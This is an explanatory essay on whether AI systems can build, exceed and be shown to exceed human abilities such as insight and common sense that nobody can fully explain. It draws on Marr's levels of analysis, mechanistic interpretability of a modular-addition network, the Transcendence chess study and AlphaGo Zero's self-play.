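# Can AI surpass human abilities that nobody can explain, and how would we test it?

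## The question and the ideas it rests on

People can do many things that nobody can fully explain. A mathematician who has been stuck on a problem for weeks suddenly sees how to solve it while doing something else. Psychologists call this insight, a solution that arrives suddenly after an impasse, usually because the solver has come to see the problem differently. Almost anyone can predict what happens to a letter when a wet teabag is left on it overnight, even without having tried it. This is an example of common sense, the everyday knowledge and inference about objects, people and situations that people expect most adults to share. Researchers have theories about insight and common sense but no complete explanation of either, and they know even less about the brain as a whole. *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018),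 an essay from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), described science as "at the very beginnings" of explaining how intelligence arises from 100 billion neurons and the 100 trillion connections between them.

Some people reason that because nobody knows how insight or common sense works, nobody can engineer it, build something better at it, or confirm that a machine had become better at it, even if it had. These are three separate claims, and each needs its own argument.

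### Building, exceeding, confirming

The claim about building is that nobody can make a thing with some ability without first knowing how that ability works. The physicist Richard Feynman's remark "What I cannot create, I do not understand," which opens the Stanford essay, doesn't support this claim, though it can sound as if it does. It implies that understanding a thing requires being able to create it, but the sceptic needs the converse, that creating a thing requires understanding it. The remark is consistent with someone creating a thing first and understanding it later, or never. The sceptic therefore has to argue separately that deliberate design from a known blueprint is the only way to get such a machine.

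A machine that matches people might still be unable to surpass them. The usual argument is that a machine built by people, or trained on human examples, would inherit human limits. This argument has little to do with ignorance of the brain, and knowing how human abilities work would not settle it, just as knowing how legs work does not determine how fast a bicycle can go.

The claim about confirming concerns the examiner. Not knowing how an ability works doesn't in itself prevent an examiner from testing it, since someone who knows nothing about muscle can time a sprint. The problem arises when there is no such measurement and the examiner has to rely on human judgement. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess as an example. In 1970 one could have asked grandmasters to grade a program's moves, and for decades the grades would have matched the program's real strength.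 By the late 1990s they no longer would have, because the moves grandmasters prefer are not always the ones that win. Chess programs can still be ranked by playing one another. Manheim worries about fields that have no such contest, where the problem would remain even if engineers understood every step their machine took.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A machine could match people without ever surpassing them, or surpass them in a way that no examiner could detect. But if no method can produce a machine that matches people, then no machine can surpass them, and there is nothing to confirm. Even if nobody knows how people do something, it does not obviously follow that every method of building a machine to do it would fail.

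### What "we do not understand it" can mean

A capacity is something a person or system can do across a range of cases, such as recognising faces or proving theorems. A mechanism is the parts, operations and organisation inside a system that produce a capacity. A child and a cash register both have the capacity to add, but they do it through very different mechanisms.

People can fail to understand a mechanism in different ways, and the usual method of classifying them goes back to David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr (1982) held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as his example.

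The top level, which Marr called computational theory, covers what the device does and why. A cash register, for example, adds 3 and 4 to get 7. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Buying an item and then returning it should cost nothing overall. Marr called it a mathematical theorem that these rules define addition, which is slightly too strong because other operations also obey all four. One such operation cubes both prices, adds the cubes and takes the cube root, so that goods at 3 and 4 come to about 4.5. Marr's main point still holds, which is that one can work out a good deal about what a device has to compute, and why, before knowing anything about its insides.

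The middle level covers how the device does it, meaning the notation it uses for the numbers and the procedure, or algorithm, it applies to them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, XXXVII in Roman numerals and 100101 in binary, and the choice of notation makes some procedures easy and others hard. To add 37 and 25 in Arabic numerals, you start from the right. You add 7 and 5, write down 2 and carry 1, then add 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 6, which makes the answer 62. This procedure doesn't work on XXXVII and XXV, because Roman numerals don't have separate columns for ones and tens.

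The bottom level is the hardware. A child adding on paper may follow exactly the same procedure as the register's circuits, though the child uses neurons and the register uses transistors. Marr also mentions a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It plays noughts and crosses using a standard procedure that cannot lose.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, explain that Marr's levels are different questions about the same system, and that each contributes something the others do not. The levels are easy to mistake for layers of size, with the whole brain at the top and its cells at the bottom.

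Marr thought the levels were only loosely connected, with many options at each, so a person can understand one level and not another. A shopper knows what the register computes but not how. A primary-school teacher knows what a pupil is computing and by what procedure, but almost nothing about the neurons involved. An engineer who had a perfect wiring diagram but had never seen a shop might trace every signal and still not know why the machine adds. Marr compared the engineer's position to studying bird flight by looking only at feathers.

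"Nobody knows how common sense works" could therefore mean that nobody has traced the neurons, that nobody knows the procedure they carry out, or that nobody can define what common sense computes as precisely as we can define addition. A sceptic has to say which kind of ignorance stops engineers from building a machine with common sense, and why.

Marr's work gives each side only partial support. He insisted that without a computational theory there could be no real understanding of what neurons do. Yet he also complained that researchers in artificial intelligence had for far too long treated a program that performed a task as though it were a theory of the task. That complaint makes sense only if people can write programs that work, at least on some tasks, without a theory of why they work. He added that often the only way to find out whether such a program would handle a particular case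 was to run it.

### Matching results and reproducing a process

Two devices can give the same answer to every sum they are tested on and still work differently. One might add by carrying digits from column to column, while the other looks up each answer in a stored table of all sums of numbers below 100. An examiner who saw only their answers to sums in that range could not tell them apart. If the examiner asked for 137 plus 225, the first device could still work out the answer, but the second would have no entry for it.

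Marr met the same situation in his own work. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for stereo matching, which recovers depth by pairing features in the left eye's image with features in the right eye's. Both algorithms followed the same theory of what had to be computed, but they used different procedures. Experiments on human perception persuaded Marr and Poggio that the brain uses something roughly like the second algorithm, not the first. Errors can be evidence about process even when correct answers are not, and the experiments could distinguish between the algorithms because different algorithms fail in different ways at their limits or without information they need.

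Anyone who claims that machines cannot do something should specify whether the claim is about results or process. For example, "No machine can have an insight" is about process, while "No machine can solve the problems that people solve by insight" is about results, and a machine could disprove it by solving those problems in a way no person ever has. The word "superhuman" is also about results when it means better than a stated group of people at a stated task under stated conditions. Alan Turing's test is, on its face, about results too, because the criterion is whether a machine's typed conversation passes for a person's.

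A sceptic may answer that process still matters, because a machine that gets right answers in the wrong way will fail on unfamiliar cases. The table of sums shows that this worry is reasonable. But it concerns results that nobody has tested yet, so wider testing can at least partly address it.

### Networks, training and benchmarks

Most of the AI systems now in dispute are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, one of the network's parameters, that sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next unit. The idea came from neuroscience, but neural networks only loosely resemble brains. Stanford HAI points out that a single number stands in for a biological synapse, which can contain a network of reactions among hundreds of kinds of molecules.

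Training automatically adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score on a stated objective. In the simplest case, a training program feeds the network an input, compares its output with the correct one, and shifts the parameters to shrink the error. The hard part is deciding which parameters to shift. A Stanford HAI essay illustrates the problem with a tennis player who mis-hits a ball, where any of 100 trillion synapses could be to blame. For artificial networks, engineers commonly use backpropagation, which works backwards from the error, layer by layer, to calculate how much each parameter contributed to it. When the essay appeared, it was still unclear how the brain solves the same problem.

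In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward, such as for winning a game. This doesn't require a list of correct outputs. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, trained this way by playing 4.9 million games against itself. According to the Stanford essay, a person would have to play 450 games a day for 30 years to get as much practice.

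A large language model is a neural network first trained to predict text. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) uses a miniature version to show how prediction can amount to more than imitating prose. Its example is the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia invents a language for the puzzle with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each "sentence" gives the starting position in 16 symbols, then the tile that moves at each step, then the full stop when the puzzle is solved. A model trained on these sentences has to predict the next move in order to predict the next symbol. If it predicts well enough from any scrambled start, it has arguably learned to solve the puzzle. Commercial models begin with human writing instead, and developers usually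 train them further to follow instructions and solve problems, partly through reinforcement learning.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The scoring rule can matter as much as the tasks.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Two announcements made four days apart in November 2026 show why the old argument has become practical. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and was widely considered the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language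 that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified both the proof and the statement it proves.

Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, but he said Claude then went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. On the same day, news came of a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI, though mathematicians had yet to finish checking it. It is therefore too early to say that a machine did something people could not. Still, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understood the computer-verified proof.

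On 24 November researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions that most people find easy. The researchers gave 544 prompts to 18 models. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and when a model got credit for a family only if it answered every variant correctly on every repeat, the average for those five models fell to 85.8 per cent.

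Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five current models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so these figures do not measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. Scores are also changing, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the benchmark over the preceding six months. The figures do show that models that reach the research frontier in mathematics can miscount mugs. Bhatia and others call this uneven profile jagged intelligence. If Marr was right that errors reveal the procedure behind them, this unevenness suggests that these systems often reach their answers by methods unlike ours, though it doesn't show how much those methods can achieve.

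## Building a capacity without knowing how it works

### The argument from ignorance

The claim that nobody can build a machine with human intelligence often rests on an argument like this:

1. To engineer a capacity, people need a theory of the mechanism that produces it.
2. Nobody has such a theory for human intelligence.
3. So nobody can engineer human intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but only while we don't know how the capacity works. Most scientists would agree that we don't. The dispute is over whether engineering requires a theory.

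*The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves, makes the best-known case that building a capacity requires understanding how it works. They were answering the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass human abilities by about 2045. "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software," they wrote, in a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, an online collection of arguments. They also thought this understanding would come slowly, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. They called this the complexity brake. A computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, so an engineer who understands one understands the rest. Allen and Greaves argued that in the brain, by contrast, evolution and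 experience have refined every circuit individually. Kling quotes this passage in *The Complexity Brake* and suggests that the same brake slows research on cancer and macroeconomics.

Allen and Greaves were arguing about when such machines would arrive, and they accepted that this might happen one day. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their case into steps and lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought copying would fail without knowledge of how the copied parts behave, and that AI research was far from creating an equivalent and was slowed by the same problem. AI Impacts found too little support for these claims about speed, since slow progress with a lot left to do doesn't show that research will miss a particular date. In this outline, most of the argument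 is about how slowly understanding grows, and little of it is about why the software needs that understanding.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a possible reason in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how. A programmer cannot write down rules that people cannot state. *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue could choose moves, but a person had to move the pieces for it. The rules of chess fit on one sheet of paper, but rules for recognising a chess piece from any angle, in any light and in any style of set are extremely hard to write.

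But Polanyi's point is an obstacle only for a builder who has to write the rules. People who can't explain how they recognise a face can still say whose face it is, and a builder can train a program on those answers without the explanation.

A sceptic can also object that without a theory, nobody knows which features of the brain matter. Stanford HAI cites theoretical work suggesting that the chemistry inside synapses may be essential to learning and memory, and calls training from a blank slate "likely an infeasible path" to more general human-like intelligence. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all", referring to artificial networks. If a neglected feature turns out to be indispensable, engineers could enlarge their networks for decades without producing the capacity they want.

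### Evolution as a builder

Natural selection produced human intelligence without any theory of how intelligence works. Genes vary, and the variants that help animals leave more offspring become more common. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of phenomenon "competence without comprehension". He liked to quote Robert Beverley, a critic of Darwin who complained in 1868 that Darwin's theory had an absurd implication, that one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought this was exactly what Darwin had discovered.

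A defender of the argument who replies that its premise was about engineers, not evolution, has to explain why engineers can't use a similar process, which Turing (1950) had already proposed. Turing estimated that a program able to hold a human conversation might need about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers would need fifty years to write it, provided "nothing went into the wastepaper basket." He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, modelled on a child's mind, and educating it. The experimenter would test how well one child machine learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, the alterations to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

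Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might still predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

Evolution, however, had billions of generations, which no laboratory has. Turing expected an experimenter to be faster, because survival is a slow way to measure an advantage and because someone who traces the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it. Backpropagation now automates a narrow version of this in neural networks. But tracing causes is a kind of understanding, so Turing only partly answers the sceptic. A builder who understands less will probably have to search for longer, even if the search doesn't require a full theory.

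Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) examines whether our own evolution shows that intelligence is easy to produce. Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion billion. Anyone who asks how intelligence arose must live on one of those planets, so they would see that evolution had succeeded there, however unlikely that was. Our existence is therefore poor evidence that producing intelligence is easy. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from evolution that human-level AI will arrive early. It doesn't support the premise that building intelligence requires a theory, because a single success without one refutes that premise, even if the success was lucky.

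### What engineers have built without the theory

"A theory of the mechanism" could mean a theory of how people exercise the capacity or of how the machine does. Deep Blue's programmers lacked a complete account of how grandmasters choose moves, but they wrote the program by hand and could inspect every part of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite Deep Blue in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as an AI that people fully understood and that was superhuman at chess. So engineers can match or exceed a human capacity without a theory of how people exercise it, at least in chess.

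Flight is the usual analogy. Allen and Greaves argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, draws the opposite lesson from birds. The first aeroplanes flew without flapping, when people still didn't understand how birds soared or kept their balance. He also cites a history of flapping aircraft that still lists a comprehensive theory of flapping as an outstanding problem. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected figures on old engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. In his view, evolution tends to produce intricate and efficient designs even where a crude one would serve human purposes, so the brain's intricacy is almost no evidence that AI must be as intricate. A sceptic who points to some feature of the brain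 has to show that AI needs it and that engineers won't soon find a way to supply it.

The Wright brothers did have theories, though. *brains planes blimps and algorithms* recounts that they studied birds, helped develop simple models of lift and tested them in wind tunnels. They knew a good deal about wings without having a full theory of birds. Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence about AI.

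Sutton (2019), a computer scientist who worked on reinforcement learning, finds the same pattern across seventy years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson*, with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers tried to build in what they knew about the problem or about their own thinking. This helped at first and then stopped helping, and eventually a more general method that used far more computation overtook their approach. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, for example, statistical methods beat programs containing expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that engineers should build in only the methods for finding knowledge, chiefly search and learning, and let the machine use them to find the knowledge.

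Sutton's examples are strong evidence that a builder doesn't need a theory of how people do the task, but they don't show that knowledge of brains is useless. Stanford HAI traces several ingredients of modern networks to neuroscience, including convolution, in which a network applies the same small filter across a whole image. Sutton lists convolution among the few things still built into modern vision systems. However, *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* reports that more detailed models of neurons had given AI no advantage by 2019. Engineers seem to have benefited from a few borrowed ideas while ignoring most of the biology.

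AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, though its builders had no general theory of how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. In 2020 AlphaFold entered a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. For most of the proteins, it came close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement. It predicts the finished shape but doesn't explain the steps by which the chain gets there. Its builders did give it a lot of other knowledge. They designed the network around the geometry of molecules, and they supplied the sequences of related proteins, which help because positions in a chain that change together over evolution often touch in the folded shape.

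However little they understood about protein folding, AlphaFold's builders needed an objective that a computer could score, which was how close a predicted shape came to the measured one. They also needed data, which laboratories had spent decades collecting, a network flexible enough to represent a good solution, and enough computation to find one. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as one likes, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the right parameters, so Stanford HAI's doubt about blank slates still applies here. A builder may also be unable to say what should count as a good answer, which is a much more serious obstacle for some human abilities than for protein shapes.

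### A network that learned to add

Researchers can see what training has built in much smaller networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 plus 50 makes 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network received each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in its input indicated that 51 comes after 50.

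At first the network memorised the training sums. It soon got them all right but did badly on sums it had never seen. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump grokking. A stored table of the training sums could not have supplied the new answers, so the network must have learned a method.

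The researchers had not given it one, and they worked out what it was only afterwards, by studying the network's parameters and internal activity. The network turns each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand. On a 113-hour clock each hour takes up about 3.19 degrees, so 100 lies at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3. Adding the numbers now means adding the angles, and the circle takes care of the wrapping round. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

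$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y$$

For 100, the cosine is about 0.75 and the sine about −0.66. For 50, they are about −0.94 and 0.35. Putting these into the identities gives

$$\cos(x+y)\approx 0.75\times(-0.94)-(-0.66)\times 0.35\approx -0.47$$

$$\sin(x+y)\approx(-0.66)\times(-0.94)+0.75\times 0.35\approx 0.88$$

The angle with that cosine and sine is about 118 degrees, which is where 37 lies on the clock.

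To turn the angle it has computed into an answer, the network gives each candidate from 0 to 112 a score, which is the cosine of the difference between the candidate's angle and the computed one. The score is highest, at 1, when the two match. If the hand moved one hour per number, the wrong answers 36 and 38 would score 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer, 37. The network widens the gap by using several clocks at once. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five, whose hands move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 hours for each step of one in the number. On the 14-hour clock, 38 scores only 0.71. A different wrong answer, 45, scores 0.998 there, because eight steps of 14 hours come to 112, one short of a full circle. But 45 scores much lower on some of the other clocks. If all five count equally, 37 gets a total of 5 and 45 gets about 1.4.

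Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing the part that belonged to any one of the five clocks sharply raised the network's error, while keeping all five parts and removing everything else cut the error by 70 per cent. This is strong evidence that the network used the method, and that the researchers hadn't just found a description that fit its answers.

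The example is limited as an argument about intelligence because modular addition already had an exact definition. In Marr's terms, the researchers had a theory of what the network should compute and lacked only the procedure. Nobody can define face recognition that precisely. Builders can still collect examples of correct answers, as the builders of AlphaFold did, but the examples may leave out cases that a definition would cover.

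*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric method in a network that learned modular addition from images. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks built much like those of Nanda and colleagues often learn a different procedure, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Researchers were still working out how best to describe networks trained only to add two years after the original decoding, when McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both procedures are versions of a more abstract one.

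### What the missing theory costs

An engineer with a theory of bridges can calculate the load at which a bridge will fail before anyone builds it. The builder of a trained network usually has to find its failures by testing, and may test at the wrong moment. Someone who tested the modular-addition network after 5,000 passes would have concluded that it could only memorise, although the general method was already forming inside it. Nanda and colleagues traced this growth after decoding the finished network, but they had no general way to predict when such a jump in performance would come. They could check the network on every possible sum, but nobody can check a language model on every question a person might ask, which is one reason the miscounted mugs in Google's benchmark come as a surprise.

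Unpredictable failures don't strengthen the original argument, because people can build a machine without being able to predict how it will fail. They do give people a reason to want the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that engineers "grow" modern AI without understanding it, and they compare the field to alchemy. They think people could build a dangerous superhuman machine without this understanding, so they regard the ignorance as a hazard, whereas Allen and Greaves thought it would slow progress.

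Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that intelligence is beyond understanding. Scientists once wrongly said the same of life. They add that the same kind of brain that evolved when people were chipping stone axes later designed nuclear reactors, which would be strange if every task needed its own unrelated principle. They concede that a particular system such as ChatGPT might remain unexplained for decades, since the same behaviour could have a thousand separate causes scattered through the network.

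Networks trained on modular multiplication offer a small piece of evidence that a network's method can be simpler than it looks. These networks worked, but their insides looked so disorderly that multiplication seemed to need a less intelligible method than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the disorder to the mathematical tool that researchers had used to look for patterns, which suits addition. A tool suited to multiplication revealed a fairly simple method. The network converts multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms. Nobody has yet explained a large language model in comparable detail.

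## How a trained system can surpass its teachers

A builder without a theory can still train a network on examples, but for most human abilities the examples come from people. One objection is that the network would therefore inherit human limits. A network trained to imitate people scores best when its outputs match theirs exactly, so perfect training would make it only as good as they are, and imperfect training would make it worse. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, who built AlphaGo Zero, took this objection seriously, writing in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that human data "may impose a ceiling" on the systems that learn from it.

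The objection holds for exact copying. But a developer can use a model that imitates many people to produce behavior that none of them shows, and can also train a system on something other than human examples.

### Pooling many people's judgements

Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, where the 3 counts the ways of choosing who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, more often than any single adviser. With eleven such advisers, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time.

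The gain depends on the advisers making different errors. If all three learned from the same faulty textbook and always go wrong together, their majority is right 70 per cent of the time, no more often than each adviser alone. If each adviser is right only 40 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time.

Imitation can turn into a vote of this kind. A network that has learned from the games of many chess players gives each possible move a probability roughly equal to the share of those players who would choose it. If the program picks moves at random with these probabilities, it blunders about as often as the players did. A setting called temperature, written τ, changes the probabilities. The program raises each one to the power 1/τ, then rescales them to add up to 1.

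Suppose that in some position 40 per cent of players choose the good move and 30 per cent make each of two blunders. At temperature 1, the program plays the good move 40 per cent of the time. At temperature 0.1, the good move becomes (0.4/0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 18, times as likely as either blunder, so the program plays it about 90 per cent of the time. But if 60 per cent of the players made the same blunder, at a low temperature the program would almost certainly make it too.

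Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this effect lets a model beat the people it learned from. They assumed unlimited data, and that each of *k* experts is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any question. A perfect imitator $\hat f$ then earns the average of what the experts $f_1,\dots,f_k$ earn, and an average cannot exceed the best of the numbers in it:

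$$R(\hat f)=\frac{R(f_1)+\dots+R(f_k)}{k}\le\max_i R(f_i)$$

This theorem is a formal version of the sceptic's objection, and it holds for exact copying. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats the best expert whenever always choosing the model's most probable answer would. They give two cases where this happens. In the first, a single expert usually picks a best answer but sometimes picks at random. In the second, several experts are each right in their own area and guess elsewhere, and the questions come from at least two of those areas. For example, a model that had learned from a chemist and a lawyer could outscore both on a mixed exam without knowing more chemistry than the chemist or more law than the lawyer.

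To test the theory, researchers trained networks on games from Lichess, a free online chess server. The training data contained only the written moves and results, not the rules, pictures of the board or the players' ratings. Each network trained only on games by players below a certain rating, then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. At higher temperatures this advantage shrank or disappeared.

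A third network, which had learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think that its teachers were too alike. In common positions, their moves varied less than those of the weaker players. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that more than random errors separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. Stronger players presumably share more of their misconceptions, which a vote can't remove.

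The low temperature raised the network's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this pattern if the gain comes mostly from avoiding occasional blunders. A gain of several hundred rating points is too large to be measurement error, and it refutes the claim that a model trained on human examples can at best equal the people who supplied them. The superiority is still modest, because in each position the model picks a move that its teachers already favoured, though it does so more consistently over a whole game than any of them could. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

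### Search and self-play

A system needs another source of examples to find moves that no teacher favours. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Its network started with random parameters, so its first games were random too.

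The network takes a board position and, without looking ahead, outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program improves on these outputs by running 1,600 simulations that follow possible continuations from the current position. The search favours moves that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win from there, and the program uses the result to update its estimate for every move that led there, so more and more of the simulations follow good moves.

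Suppose the network at first gives move A a probability of 60 per cent, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. The search finds that A leads to a bad position a few moves later, and it runs 400 simulations on A, 1,100 on B and 100 on C. These counts give new probabilities of about 25, 69 and 6 per cent, which the program uses to choose its move. It repeats this process until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.

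Training then adjusts the network so that its first glance comes closer to what the search concluded and to how the game turned out. The quantity it reduces is

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\mathsf T}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

In the first term, *v* is the network's prediction of the result and *z* is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities **p** match the search's probabilities **π**. The third penalizes large parameters. Training then repeats with the improved network, which makes the search stronger and the games it produces better.

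The search and the game results replaced the human examples that AlphaGo had learned from. The program improved steadily, although earlier research had suggested that training a program on its own judgments could make it oscillate or forget what it had learned. One reason is presumably that the rules, not the program's judgments, decide who wins. Even before the network has learned anything, the rules give the correct result of a finished game. The network can learn from those results to judge late positions, then the positions before them.

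After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Silver and colleagues also tested the ceiling more directly by training a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Predicting experts' moves better therefore did not mean playing better, and the objection implies that a machine can surpass its teachers only if the two differ. A larger AlphaGo Zero later won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which used human data and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

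Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge." People still supplied the rules, the network design and the search procedure, but not knowledge of how to play well. For Go, they could hardly have written that knowledge as a program. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had been able to find successful rules of thumb for judging Go positions. AlphaGo Zero found many standard human corner sequences on its own, and later favored some variations that professionals hadn't known.

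Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. On the Elo scale, which predicts how often one player will beat another, the larger version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. But search speed doesn't explain the results of AlphaZero, a more general version that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one design. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine.

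### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

If AlphaZero's network contains chess knowledge that people lack, perhaps people can learn it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the network contains many human chess concepts, although it was trained without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts unfamiliar to people and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

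Schut and colleagues had no list of new concepts to look for, so they started from AlphaZero's plans. The network's activity for each position can be written as a list of numbers. They compared the sequence of moves that the search selected with worse sequences it had explored. They looked for a small set of weights that made the weighted sum of the activity at least as high at every step of the selected sequence as at the matching step of the worse ones. Each set of weights was a candidate concept, something that AlphaZero's plan seemed to aim for. Reversing the comparison can also find things that a plan avoids.

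The researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They took an earlier, weaker copy of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the finished program about positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from human games could account for those concepts just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games could.

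The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were, and the researchers had no adequate description of them. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
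| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

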